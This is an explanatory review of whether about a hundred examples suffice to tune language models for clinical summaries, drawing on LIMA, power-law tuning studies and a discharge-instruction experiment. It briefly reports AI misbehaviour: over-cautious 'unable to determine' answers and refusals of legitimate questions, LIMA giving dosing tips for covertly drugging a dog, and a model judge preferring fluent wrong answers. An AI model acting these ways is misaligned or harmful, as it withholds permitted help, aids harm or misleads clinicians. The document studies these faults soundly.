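# Tuning language models for clinical summarisation with about a hundred examples: when it is enough and when it is not

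## What clinical summarisation asks of a model, and what tuning can change

Clinical summarisation means turning medical notes, reports or consultations into a shorter text for clinicians or patients. Clinicians have long done this by hand, but hospitals now give part of the work to large language models, through tools such as Epic's chart summaries, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026, *OmitEHR*). A general-purpose model can summarise a chart without extra training. However, each hospital has its own headings, habits and readers, and one that wants a model to fit them often has about a hundred good example summaries to tune it with. Whether that is enough depends on what the summary has to do.

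### The tasks

Four tasks recur in the research. In each, the *source* is the clinical text that goes into the model. A *reference summary* is written by a person and serves as a training target or as the standard in a test. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Task | Source | Summary | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings to impression | The radiologist's detailed description of a scan | The few conclusions that matter for care | 160 to 61 |
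| Hospital notes to brief hospital course | Notes from the stay | What happened during the stay, for other clinicians | 2,267 to 564 |
| Hospital course to discharge instructions | The brief hospital course | What happened and what to do at home, for the patient | 859 to 145 |
| Consultation to note | Transcript of doctor and patient talking | A visit note in fixed sections | about 1,230 to 490 |

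The radiology row describes the CT and MRI reports in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023); chest X-ray findings are shorter still. For the hospital course, *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) used the rest of the discharge note as the source. This is an easier task than that of Lin and colleagues, who used every note from the admission except the discharge summary, about 580 sentences per patient.

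The two discharge texts are the hardest to automate by copying. Clinicians have to write both from scratch because no earlier note contains them, according to *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The hospital course is written for clinicians and the instructions for patients. *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024) describes a system that uses the hospital course to generate the instructions, so an error in the hospital course can pass into the instructions.

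Even within a single task, the length of the note relative to the conversation varies a good deal from place to place. The consultation figures in the table come from ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated visits, where the note is about two-fifths as long as the conversation. In the rehabilitation sessions of *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), therapists wrote roughly one word for every thirteen spoken. A model tuned to match the ACI-Bench ratio would write far too much for the rehabilitation clinic.

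### From base model to adapter

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B answers in two sentences and stops. It is an *instruction-tuned model*, which means it has also trained on requests paired with good responses, so it follows the request.

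This further training is called *instruction tuning*. Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, describe each example as a triple of instruction, input and output. For a hospital, the triple might be "Summarise this stay for the patient", the hospital course, and the text that a clinician wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive token of the clinician's text more probable. It treats the tokens of a heading in the hospital's house style the same way as those of a dose that appears nowhere in the source.

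A hospital can also leave the model's weights unchanged and put worked examples in the prompt ahead of the new case. These *in-context examples* affect the output only while they are in the prompt, and their number depends on how much text the model can take at once. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) studied an Epic tool with a limit of 8,192 tokens, input and output together. At the average lengths in Aali and colleagues' data, two worked hospital courses and a new case would exceed that limit. Kahl and colleagues give a limit of 400,000 tokens for the later GPT-5.1, enough for more than a hundred such examples, though they add that a longer prompt costs more and can confuse the output.

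The *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, falls between these options. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte model, the adapter took up 35 megabytes. A hospital could therefore keep one adapter for radiology and another for discharge instructions and swap them on a single model.

### Four requirements

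An "aligned" summary matches what clinicians and patients need in at least four respects: format and style, choice of content, faithfulness to the source, and handling of incomplete or contradictory records. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), a digest of feedback on tools that write notes from consultations, includes complaints about all four. Providers ask for concise bulleted text and report missing symptoms and plans, fabricated details, and diagnoses that conflict with the patient's chart.

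Format and style cover headings, length, tone and reading level. Faults in these are the easiest to see, since a reader doesn't need to open the chart to spot a paragraph that should have been a list.

Choosing what to include is harder. An *omission* is a key fact in the source that the summary leaves out, so to find one, someone has to decide which facts are key. Lin and colleagues had a model compare 2.9 million source sentences with the hospital courses that clinicians had written. It found that 5.9% of the sentences appeared there directly, 30.5% were indirectly related to the text, and 63.5% were unrelated. What to include also depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions arose because emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things, all got the same prompt.

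Faithfulness means that the source supports everything in the summary. Many papers call a breach of this a hallucination, but *unsupported statement* is plainer. Such a statement can be subtly wrong, as in one of Kahl and colleagues' cases, where a cardiology note recorded severe narrowing of the aortic valve and the summary called it moderate.

Omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations, though the size of the gap varies between studies. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries and counted 46 about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or errors. The physicians were volunteering remarks rather than checking each statement, so plausible falsehoods would have drawn no comment. An evaluation of GPT-4 emergency summaries cited by Lin and colleagues found omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated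 and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, blinded clinicians rated the model's summaries less complete than the physicians', about equally correct, and more concise. The total scores did not differ, so a hospital looking only at totals would have missed the gap in completeness. Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), so a single rate means little without the task and the method of counting.

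A model must also handle faulty records. People forget this requirement, perhaps because test sets tend to treat the record as the truth. Real records disagree with each other. In *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (2026), the allergy lists of a hospital and of primary care in Madrid matched less well than expected by chance, and five patients had an allergy that appeared only in free text. Missing entries are also ambiguous. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) proposes a status label for each part of the record, so that "no allergies on file" is not mistaken for "no allergies".

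This differs from faithfulness, as an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, shows. They added to hospital records a diagnosis that nothing else in the record mentioned, worded as an open possibility, and had models write the hospital course. Their main model carried the added diagnosis into about 25% of summaries when it was one that often occurs with the patient's main illness, and 16% when it was not. The diagnosis was almost always still described as "possible", and in a narrow sense those summaries were faithful, since the words were in the source. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs accepted only 14 of the insertions as unsupported diagnoses, so the rates are rough. But seven of those 14 had carried over, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt needless tests or a change in care.

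Models also make errors when the record lacks a fact. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's consultations never mention, where the right answer is that the information is insufficient. When given all the consultations, three of four models answered anyway 25% to 30% of the time, and the fourth did so 9% of the time. All four invented answers less often when given only the latest visit, at rates between 0.6% and 12%. These questions don't test summarisation directly, and one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024.

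### Why a hundred examples might teach these unequally

Every example in a set of a hundred shows the format, so the model sees a hundred similar demonstrations of it. This fits Lambert's description of instruction tuning as the stage that teaches formatting and the basis of instruction-following.

Every example also shows a choice of content, but the right choice depends on the patient. Knowing what matters after a hip replacement is little help in summarising a case of liver failure, and a hundred discharges may include one case of liver failure or none. Lin and colleagues built their data for learning clinicians' choices from 5,000 admissions, and they needed that many because patients vary, not because the format was difficult.

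Tuning can make a model's summaries less faithful. Doctors know their patients, and properly include facts that are not in the notes the model receives. Training on their summaries can therefore teach the model to add unsupported facts. Examples without such facts remove that pressure, but they show the model what to avoid only by leaving it out.

The tuning set contains the fewest examples of conduct, such as flagging a gap or conflict in the record. If one record in ten has a gap or conflict that matters, a hundred examples contain ten, and those ten help only if the reference summary flags the problem. Tuning could also make the model too cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a clinical decision is possible on partial information. Prompting for caution made models answer "unable to determine" more often, both when the information was insufficient and when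 it was sufficient. A handful of tuning examples could plausibly have the same effect, so that the model writes "the notes do not state" about something the notes do state.

All this is a prediction from how the training works, and experiments could overturn it.

### An invented example

The hospital course below is invented, and so is the patient summary that follows it.

> 1. A 71-year-old woman with known heart failure had three days of breathlessness and swollen legs.
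> 2. A chest X-ray showed fluid in both lungs and no pneumonia.
> 3. She received furosemide by drip and lost 4 kg, and her breathing returned to normal.
> 4. Her kidney function was worse on day 3. Ramipril was stopped and should not be restarted before a blood test in one week.
> 5. She was discharged on furosemide tablets, 40 mg once a day.

> You came to hospital because you were short of breath and your legs were swollen. Your heart failure had caused pulmonary oedema. We gave you a medicine through a drip to remove the extra fluid, and your breathing got better. At home, take one 40 mg furosemide tablet (a water tablet) every day. You have an appointment with your cardiologist in two weeks.

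"Pulmonary oedema" is accurate, but it is jargon, which is a fault of style. The patient needed "fluid in your lungs". The cardiology appointment is an unsupported statement, since nothing in the five lines mentions one. A busy reader would let it through because it sounds sensible. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) accept general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed" without support, but a specific appointment is a claim about this patient, so it needs support.

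The most harmful error is the omission of line 4, because a woman with ramipril in her cupboard will go home and take it. The remaining requirement is to flag contradictions in the source. If line 5 had also listed ramipril among the tablets to take at home, no summary would be safe until somebody had settled which line was right, and the model should flag the conflict to the clinician.

Researchers often score summaries with *ROUGE*, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The ROUGE-L version looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Changing "40 mg" to "400 mg" barely lowers the overlap, even though it makes the summary dangerous, while replacing "short of breath" with "struggling to breathe" lowers it more, even though the summary is still correct.

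### Why a hundred

Limits on clinicians' time largely explain the figure of about a hundred examples. Hegselmann and colleagues had two final-year medical students mark the unsupported statements in 100 doctor-written summaries. Even with sources deliberately kept short, this took each student 30 hours, plus another 6 to agree on the results. At that pace, a thousand summaries would take both students nine working weeks, not including any time to correct them. Aali and colleagues had 270,033 pairs of notes and hospital courses but checked 100 by hand, citing the resources needed for manual review as one reason.

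Privacy rules keep hospitals from pooling their data. Nazar and colleagues cite HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, which require names, addresses and other personal details to be removed from training data and sometimes require patients' consent. Lin and colleagues could publish their code but not their notes, even after de-identification.

Some archives are small. The rehabilitation study had 45 sessions from one site. Among public sets of complete consultations, *ACI-BENCH* (2023) lists one with 57 encounters and describes its own, with 207, as the largest. Van Veen and colleagues could use 126 of those 207 for their task. Discharge notes can be much more plentiful. Xu and colleagues assembled 109,168 emergency admissions with both discharge texts from a single public database. For that task, a hospital may have plenty of summaries but too few that somebody has checked.

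A hundred examples is far too few by the usual advice. Nazar and colleagues say that tuning generally needs at least a few thousand examples, or tens of thousands, to produce gains. Hegselmann and colleagues tuned on a hundred anyway, citing LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to align a base model.

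## Why a small set might be enough: the LIMA result and later tests of it

The case for small tuning sets goes back to an experiment at Meta. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without the reinforcement learning from human ratings that OpenAI had used for its assistants. People still often liked the resulting chat assistant's answers as much as those of the commercial products of the day.

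### The LIMA experiment

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from websites: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of fiction from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks, using one example from each of 50 tasks, including summarisation. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share a uniform voice. The answers total about 685,000 tokens. At the average lengths given earlier, a hundred hospital courses contain roughly 56,000 tokens of target text, and a hundred discharge instructions fewer than 15,000. LIMA's set therefore has about 12 times as much target text as the hospital courses and nearly 50 times as much as the discharge instructions.

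Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative about the effect of training data, because Alpaca was the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failures.

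People who cite LIMA tend to leave out how the model was trained. The researchers adjusted all of its weights, whereas a hospital would more likely train an adapter. They ran 15 epochs, or passes through the data. The model got worse at predicting held-out text, normally a sign of overfitting, while its answers got better. The researchers therefore had no automatic measure they could trust, so they used 50 further prompts to pick a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. A hospital that copied this method would need cases beyond its hundred and somebody to read the output.

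LIMA also reports, in a footnote, that LLaMA 7B, about a ninth of the size of the main model, could learn from 1,000 examples but gave more stable results with at least 2,000. This matters for hospitals that want to run a small model on their own machines.

The team used that smaller model to find out why so little data had worked. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6.

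- **Diversity.** Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers admit.
- **Quality.** Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the training set up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

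The last result is the famous one, but the grading scale weakens it. Answers score higher for being relevant, clear, complete and detailed, and an answer moves from 5 to 6 by being better organised, with headings or bullet points. The scale doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A plateau in these scores may therefore mean that the model had learned what a good answer looks like, and more data might still have made its answers correct more often.

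Two smaller additions to the data are more relevant to a set of a hundred. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. When the researchers added 30 dialogues and tuned the base model again, excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In preliminary work they had also noticed that the model couldn't reliably follow requests for a particular structure, such as summarising an article in bullet points. Adding six examples with structural demands greatly improved this, and the model could then write a marketing plan under prescribed headings, although its tuning examples included no marketing plans. The tests were tiny (ten conversations, a few structured prompts), and both additions were made to a set of about a thousand other examples. Still,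 the improvement from 30 dialogues is large, and so few are unlikely to have taught the model English or how conversation works.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model trained on forum rants, encyclopaedias and discharge letters can continue any of them, and tuning trains it to produce the kind of text wanted. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

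LIMA's hypothesis combines three claims: a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, tuning teaches style, and a few examples are enough for tuning. One of these can be true without the others. For instance, a model might get all its medical knowledge from pretraining and still need ten thousand examples to use it reliably. LIMA tested the third claim, for general chat, and inferred the other two. A hospital with a hundred summaries depends mostly on the third claim, but whether that claim holds for a given task depends on how much of the task is style.

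### The power law

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) asked the same question about tasks with checkable results. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on school mathematics, questions that require chaining two facts, coding, and instructions with precise constraints. They used training sets of 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier when a dataset was too small. Like the LIMA team, they adjusted all the weights.

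On every task, performance rose with the number of examples along a power law:

P = aD^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Multiplying D by ten multiplies P by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting point, so a large b means a flat curve. The published constants for Llama-3-8B give the following results.

| Task | b | Fitted score, 100 examples | Fitted score, 1,000 examples | Relative gain per tenfold increase |
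|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Two-fact questions | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Constrained instructions, Conifer data | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Constrained instructions, Dolly data | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 10% |

A curve like this has no point at which the data becomes "enough". A hundred examples take the mathematics score to 35.5%, and all 7,500 would take it to about 62%, so the first hundred account for more than half of the full-data score, but the remaining 7,400 still add a great deal. For coding, the extra data adds little. The formula only summarises a handful of measured points, and it fails at the extremes. With no examples it gives a score of zero, which is wrong for any model that can already do some of the task, and past about 280,000 examples it gives a mathematics score above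 100%.

The two instruction rows support LIMA's claim about data quality. According to the fitted curves, a hundred Conifer examples do as well as nearly 4,000 from Dolly. The Conifer examples, like the test prompts, set explicit constraints such as a required format, while Dolly's are everyday questions. "Quality" here therefore mostly means similarity to the task, which is encouraging for a hospital whose few summaries come from its own wards.

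Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the types of mistake in wrong answers from Llama-3 models tuned on 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. The required format was a chain of sub-questions with answers, followed by the final result. Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This is the best evidence so far that a hundred examples teach format but only partly teach other skills, though the format here was the same short pattern in every example.

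The results gave less support to the claim about knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and tuned the model on a question about each. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, so tuning can teach a model new facts. The same model was less able to use those facts, reaching only 37% on questions that required combining the event with another fact. Invented versions of the events caused many of the errors.

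### When the wrong answer wins

In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B twice, once on LIMA's 1,000 examples and once on 1,000 mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. They also showed GPT-4o both answers to each question, with the same instructions the LIMA team had used, and asked which was better. GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's answer better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time.

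If both tests used the same answers, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer on at least 70% of the questions, since the LIMA version won 84.4% of the comparisons and was right on only 14.7% of the questions. On at least 16% of the questions, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one. The LIMA version wrote like a helpful assistant, while the mathematics version wrote terse working in a fixed pattern.

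The bias doesn't always appear. On the two-fact questions, GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model by 57% to 20%, and that model was also more accurate (36% against 21%). A preference score alone therefore can't show which model is more accurate. The judge here was also a model, whereas LIMA's headline results came from people. That difference gives only limited reassurance about LIMA's results, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers almost as often as crowd workers agreed with each other (78% against 82%).

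The same warning applies in hospitals. A clinician who compares two summaries without opening the chart is in much the same position as GPT-4o was, and will tend to prefer the one that reads like a good discharge letter. Tuning on a hundred examples is a very good way to make a model write in that style.

### Measuring a task by the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis against the power-law result in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that critics read it as promising that performance will quickly reach its maximum, when "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined. To make the hypothesis precise, they define *task complexity* as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. The program may use a pretrained model, which doesn't count towards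 its length. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would otherwise require an enormous program, a very short one is enough if it has access to the model.

No one can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones of three kinds: those containing a prompt with worked examples, those containing compressed training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and those containing the finished weights of an adapter. They measured each program's length and score. This gives only an upper limit on the complexity, because a shorter program might exist.

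Without adaptation, none of their pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much larger programs barely improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a half-kilobyte program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

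This does not show that a hundred examples are enough, even though a hundred summaries take up far more than half a kilobyte. The measure counts only the size of the finished adapters, which the researchers trained on the full datasets, up to 395,000 examples for mathematics. An adaptation can be small in bits and still take a great many examples to find. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. That result also supports using small adapters but does not show how many examples are needed to train them.

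Raghavendra and colleagues and Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore disagree less than they seem to. A short program can give most of the achievable score, while the rest can still require a lot of data. They disagree about whether to call that superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar dispute, because it counted as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer. Those changes were enough to make a model's answers safe and non-toxic, but left a gap on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the definition to the output layer, and found that training it alone gave neither short programs nor high scores. For clinical use, the label matters less than the finding that output-layer changes made answers safe more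 easily than they made them correct.

### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Much of the later work turns on a distinction between *eliciting* an ability that the model already has and *teaching* one that it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference. Give a model its training examples one at a time. Before it learns from each, record how surprised it is by the correct answer, in bits. Add these up, then subtract the surprise that the finished model would show on the same number of new examples:

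EDL = (total surprise on first sight of n training examples) − n × (average surprise of the finished model on a new example)

The remainder, called the *excess description length*, is the information the model took from the training set and can use elsewhere. If the answers are random, it is about zero, however well the model memorises them.

Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show how examples can differ in value. Suppose a model can answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the only open question is which kind of answer the user wants, one example can settle it. When a task requires both a format and an ability, the model learns the format early because there are few possibilities, and learns the ability more slowly. They describe these cases as illustrations, and real training mixes the effects. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to actual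 models and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, eliciting it takes only a few bits from a single example.

Model size seems to determine which of the two is happening. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from a stronger model were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter also worked on that version. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion versions gained little or got worse even though their validation loss improved, so a team watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

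*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. On problems of medium difficulty, the model started at about 10% accuracy and needed at least 500 worked solutions to reach about 90%. On hard problems, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of data and flattened at around 65%. Training on problems chosen for their similarity to the test improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a random set. These findings are compatible with the result with 29 solutions, since "substantial" is a lower bar than 90%, but they contradict the idea that careful selection can replace several hundred examples.

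*LIMI* (2025) makes the opposite case for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Training on 78 curated samples gave scores about 40% higher, in relative terms, than those of a version of GLM-4.5 trained on 10,000 coding samples. But the two sets also contained different kinds of samples. Another version, trained on 260 samples of a third type, scored 39.2%, almost the same as the 40.9% from the 10,000. The amount of data therefore explains very little of the gap between the 78-sample and 10,000-sample results, and the subject of the samples may explain most of it.

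Comparing models word by word gives similar results. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked at each position in a text whether two models would choose the same next token. An instruction-tuned model and its base model differ less as an answer gets longer, and earlier work had found that they differ mostly in stylistic words. When one of the models is a reasoning model, disagreement falls to about 20% of positions, then rises to around 30%. This rise doesn't appear when a small reasoning model is compared with a large one, so the difference in size isn't the cause. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following". Even so, most of the differing words were ones like "wait" and "perhaps", and a changed "perhaps" counts the same as a changed dose in this measure.

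### A hundred examples for which model?

LIMA and the power-law experiments both started from base models. Raghavendra and colleagues chose base models because instruction-tuned models had probably already been trained on similar tasks. Most hospitals would start from an instruction-tuned model, where the same hundred examples would serve a different purpose.

With a base model, some of the hundred examples go towards teaching it to follow requests, which leaves only the rest for teaching it the hospital's own preferences.

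Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this by comparing models before and after their general post-training, which includes instruction tuning. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes for a test of instruction-following. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, needed more than 6 gigabytes for GSM8K. After post-training, both models scored higher, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference, so the models already had nearly everything that a tuning set could have supplied.

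It is unclear how far this applies to discharge summaries. The researchers point out that the developers of both models had included training data for the two tests in post-training, so some of the collapse is due to that earlier training. General models have also been trained to summarise, but not on one hospital's private notes or in its house style. A hundred examples still help with those, although less than they would help a base model.

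Starting from an instruction-tuned model also has a drawback. When Raghavendra and colleagues considered teaching their news events to the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, they found that it had learned to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Attempts to remove this habit, for example with larger updates, damaged the model's behaviour. A hospital could run into the same problem with a model that has a firm habit of adding general health advice or telling the reader to consult a doctor. Some of the hospital's hundred examples would then go towards undoing that earlier training.

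A gain from a hundred examples therefore means little unless one knows the starting model. A large gain on a base model may only mean that the model has learned to follow instructions, an ability a hospital can get for free. This caveat applies to the hundred-summary experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues.

### From chat to clinical summaries

None of these experiments used clinical notes, so applying their results to the four requirements takes some guesswork, more for some requirements than for others.

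Models learn format and style best from small sets. Six examples fixed LIMA's trouble with prescribed structures, including bullet-point summaries, and format errors in the mathematics experiments levelled off by a hundred examples. A hundred examples, perhaps far fewer, should be enough to teach a model a hospital's headings, length and tone. It is less certain that they would teach conditional rules, because a heading used only after surgery, for example, would appear only in the surgical cases.

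The evidence is mixed on whether a hundred examples are enough to teach a model what to include in a summary. A large model may already know what matters after a heart attack or in liver failure, and only need to learn from the examples who the reader is. A hundred could be ample for this kind of elicitation. If the model must instead learn separately what this hospital wants for each kind of patient, Donoway and colleagues' model of coverage applies. A random sample needs on average about n log n examples to include each of n equally common kinds of case at least once, so a hundred examples would cover about 26 kinds. Real diagnoses are far from equally common, so the true number is lower.

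Average scores will not reveal the gaps. In another of their simplified cases, a rule that applies to 1% of patients raises the average by only 1% of the improvement it makes for those patients. Including a case also doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested tuned models on their own training examples, recast as multiple-choice questions, and found that on average 15.3% remained unlearned after training had converged. The causes included rare patterns, missing background knowledge and inconsistent examples. Their datasets weren't clinical, and picking an option is different from writing a summary, but a hospital's unusual cases are also rare patterns and could go unlearned for the same reason.

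LIMA provides almost no evidence about faithfulness, because most chat prompts come with no source text. Some of its published answers are still worrying. In a story about the first moon landing, Buzz Aldrin steps out before Neil Armstrong, although an earlier answer in the same conversation credited Armstrong with the first step. An answer about how to quiet a neighbour's dog includes a first-person claim to have used an antihistamine on dogs. The first example is a story and the second reads like a forum post, so they are little evidence about summaries, but both show how easily a model that writes fluently in the right style makes things up.

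In one version of the news experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues placed the relevant event in the prompt. This version is a better guide because, as in summarisation, the model has to use a text it is given.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Direct questions correct | Two-fact questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49% | 34% |
| LIMA's 1,000 chat examples | 58% | 48% |
| About 2,700 examples of the task | 86% | 71% |

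Chat examples slightly improved the model's use of the supplied text, and task examples improved it much more. The task set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. The best version still got more than a quarter of the two-fact questions wrong, even though the event was in the supplied text.

The closest parallel to handling faulty records is LIMA's safety data. The 1,000 training examples included 13 with answers that partly or fully refused a harmful request and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did better when the problem was explicit. For example, it refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it gave dosing guidelines to someone who wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food in a way that would look natural. A hundred clinical examples might contain about as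 many flagged gaps and contradictions as LIMA had refusals, and most contradictions in a record are implicit. A drug might be stopped on page two and listed again on page nine, with nothing in the request to suggest that anything is wrong.

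## The direct test: one hundred discharge summaries, cleaned and uncleaned

A 2024 experiment by Hegselmann and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing a hospital's hundred examples. They tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on a hundred discharge instructions as doctors had written them, and another copy on the same hundred after removing whatever the source didn't support. The copy tuned on cleaned summaries made 1.55 unsupported statements per summary, compared with 2.60 for the other, and left out just as many key facts. Llama 2 and GPT-4, the other main model in the experiment, date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The comparison between the two training sets is a better guide because it concerns the examples, which a hospital can choose.

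### The notes

The texts come from MIMIC-IV-Note, a database of 331,793 de-identified notes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The brief hospital course served as the source and the discharge instructions as the reference summary. The hospital course averages 552 words, compared with 2,089 for everything in the note before the instructions. The researchers chose the hospital course partly to give the people checking the summaries less to read.

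Many of the instructions were unsuitable for training. Some were fixed templates for use after a particular operation, and others included greetings, good wishes or headings such as "Why were you in the hospital?". An automatic filter dropped or trimmed these and left 100,175 pairs. A researcher with medical training checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found nine where the filter had cut important content, typically because it treated a closing phrase like "Please follow up with your PCP" (the primary care doctor) as the end of the text. The team then kept only pairs with a source of at most 4,000 characters and a summary of at least 600. That left 26,178 pairs, from which they drew 100 at random.

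The filtering makes the experiment tidier but less representative of a real ward. A hospital's own hundred summaries may be full of templates and headings, and some of its patients will have had long, complicated stays, but the experiment covers neither.

### Labelling the unsupported statements

The two medical students who labelled the summaries, and who also co-wrote the paper, treated the hospital course as the only source of truth about the patient. They marked each error separately, as the shortest stretch of text that would have to change to make the sentence correct. If a summary said the patient had received Tylenol and ciprofloxacin and the hospital course mentioned neither, they counted two errors.

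Each error got one of eleven labels. Nine are for unsupported facts, divided by subject, such as condition, procedure, medication or time. The other two are for statements that contradict the source and statements that contradict general medical knowledge.

What counted as an error often depended on small rulings, some of which the students added as they went along. A patient summary can describe "neutropenia" in the source as a low white blood cell count, because that is a fair simplification. But "Your medication plan is attached" is an error if the source doesn't mention a plan, even though one may well have been attached.

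The students found 286 errors in the 100 doctor-written summaries. The most common label was "unsupported word" (76), a catch-all that also covers stretches mixing several kinds of error. There were also 52 unsupported conditions, 35 unsupported times and 34 unsupported medications. Fifteen statements contradicted the source, and none contradicted medical knowledge. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) reused the labels and calculated that the unsupported stretches make up 7.33% of the tokens.

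Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these usually aren't mistakes by the doctors, since a doctor may, for example, have changed the plan just before discharge. As training targets, though, they serve as 286 small examples of adding information that isn't in the source.

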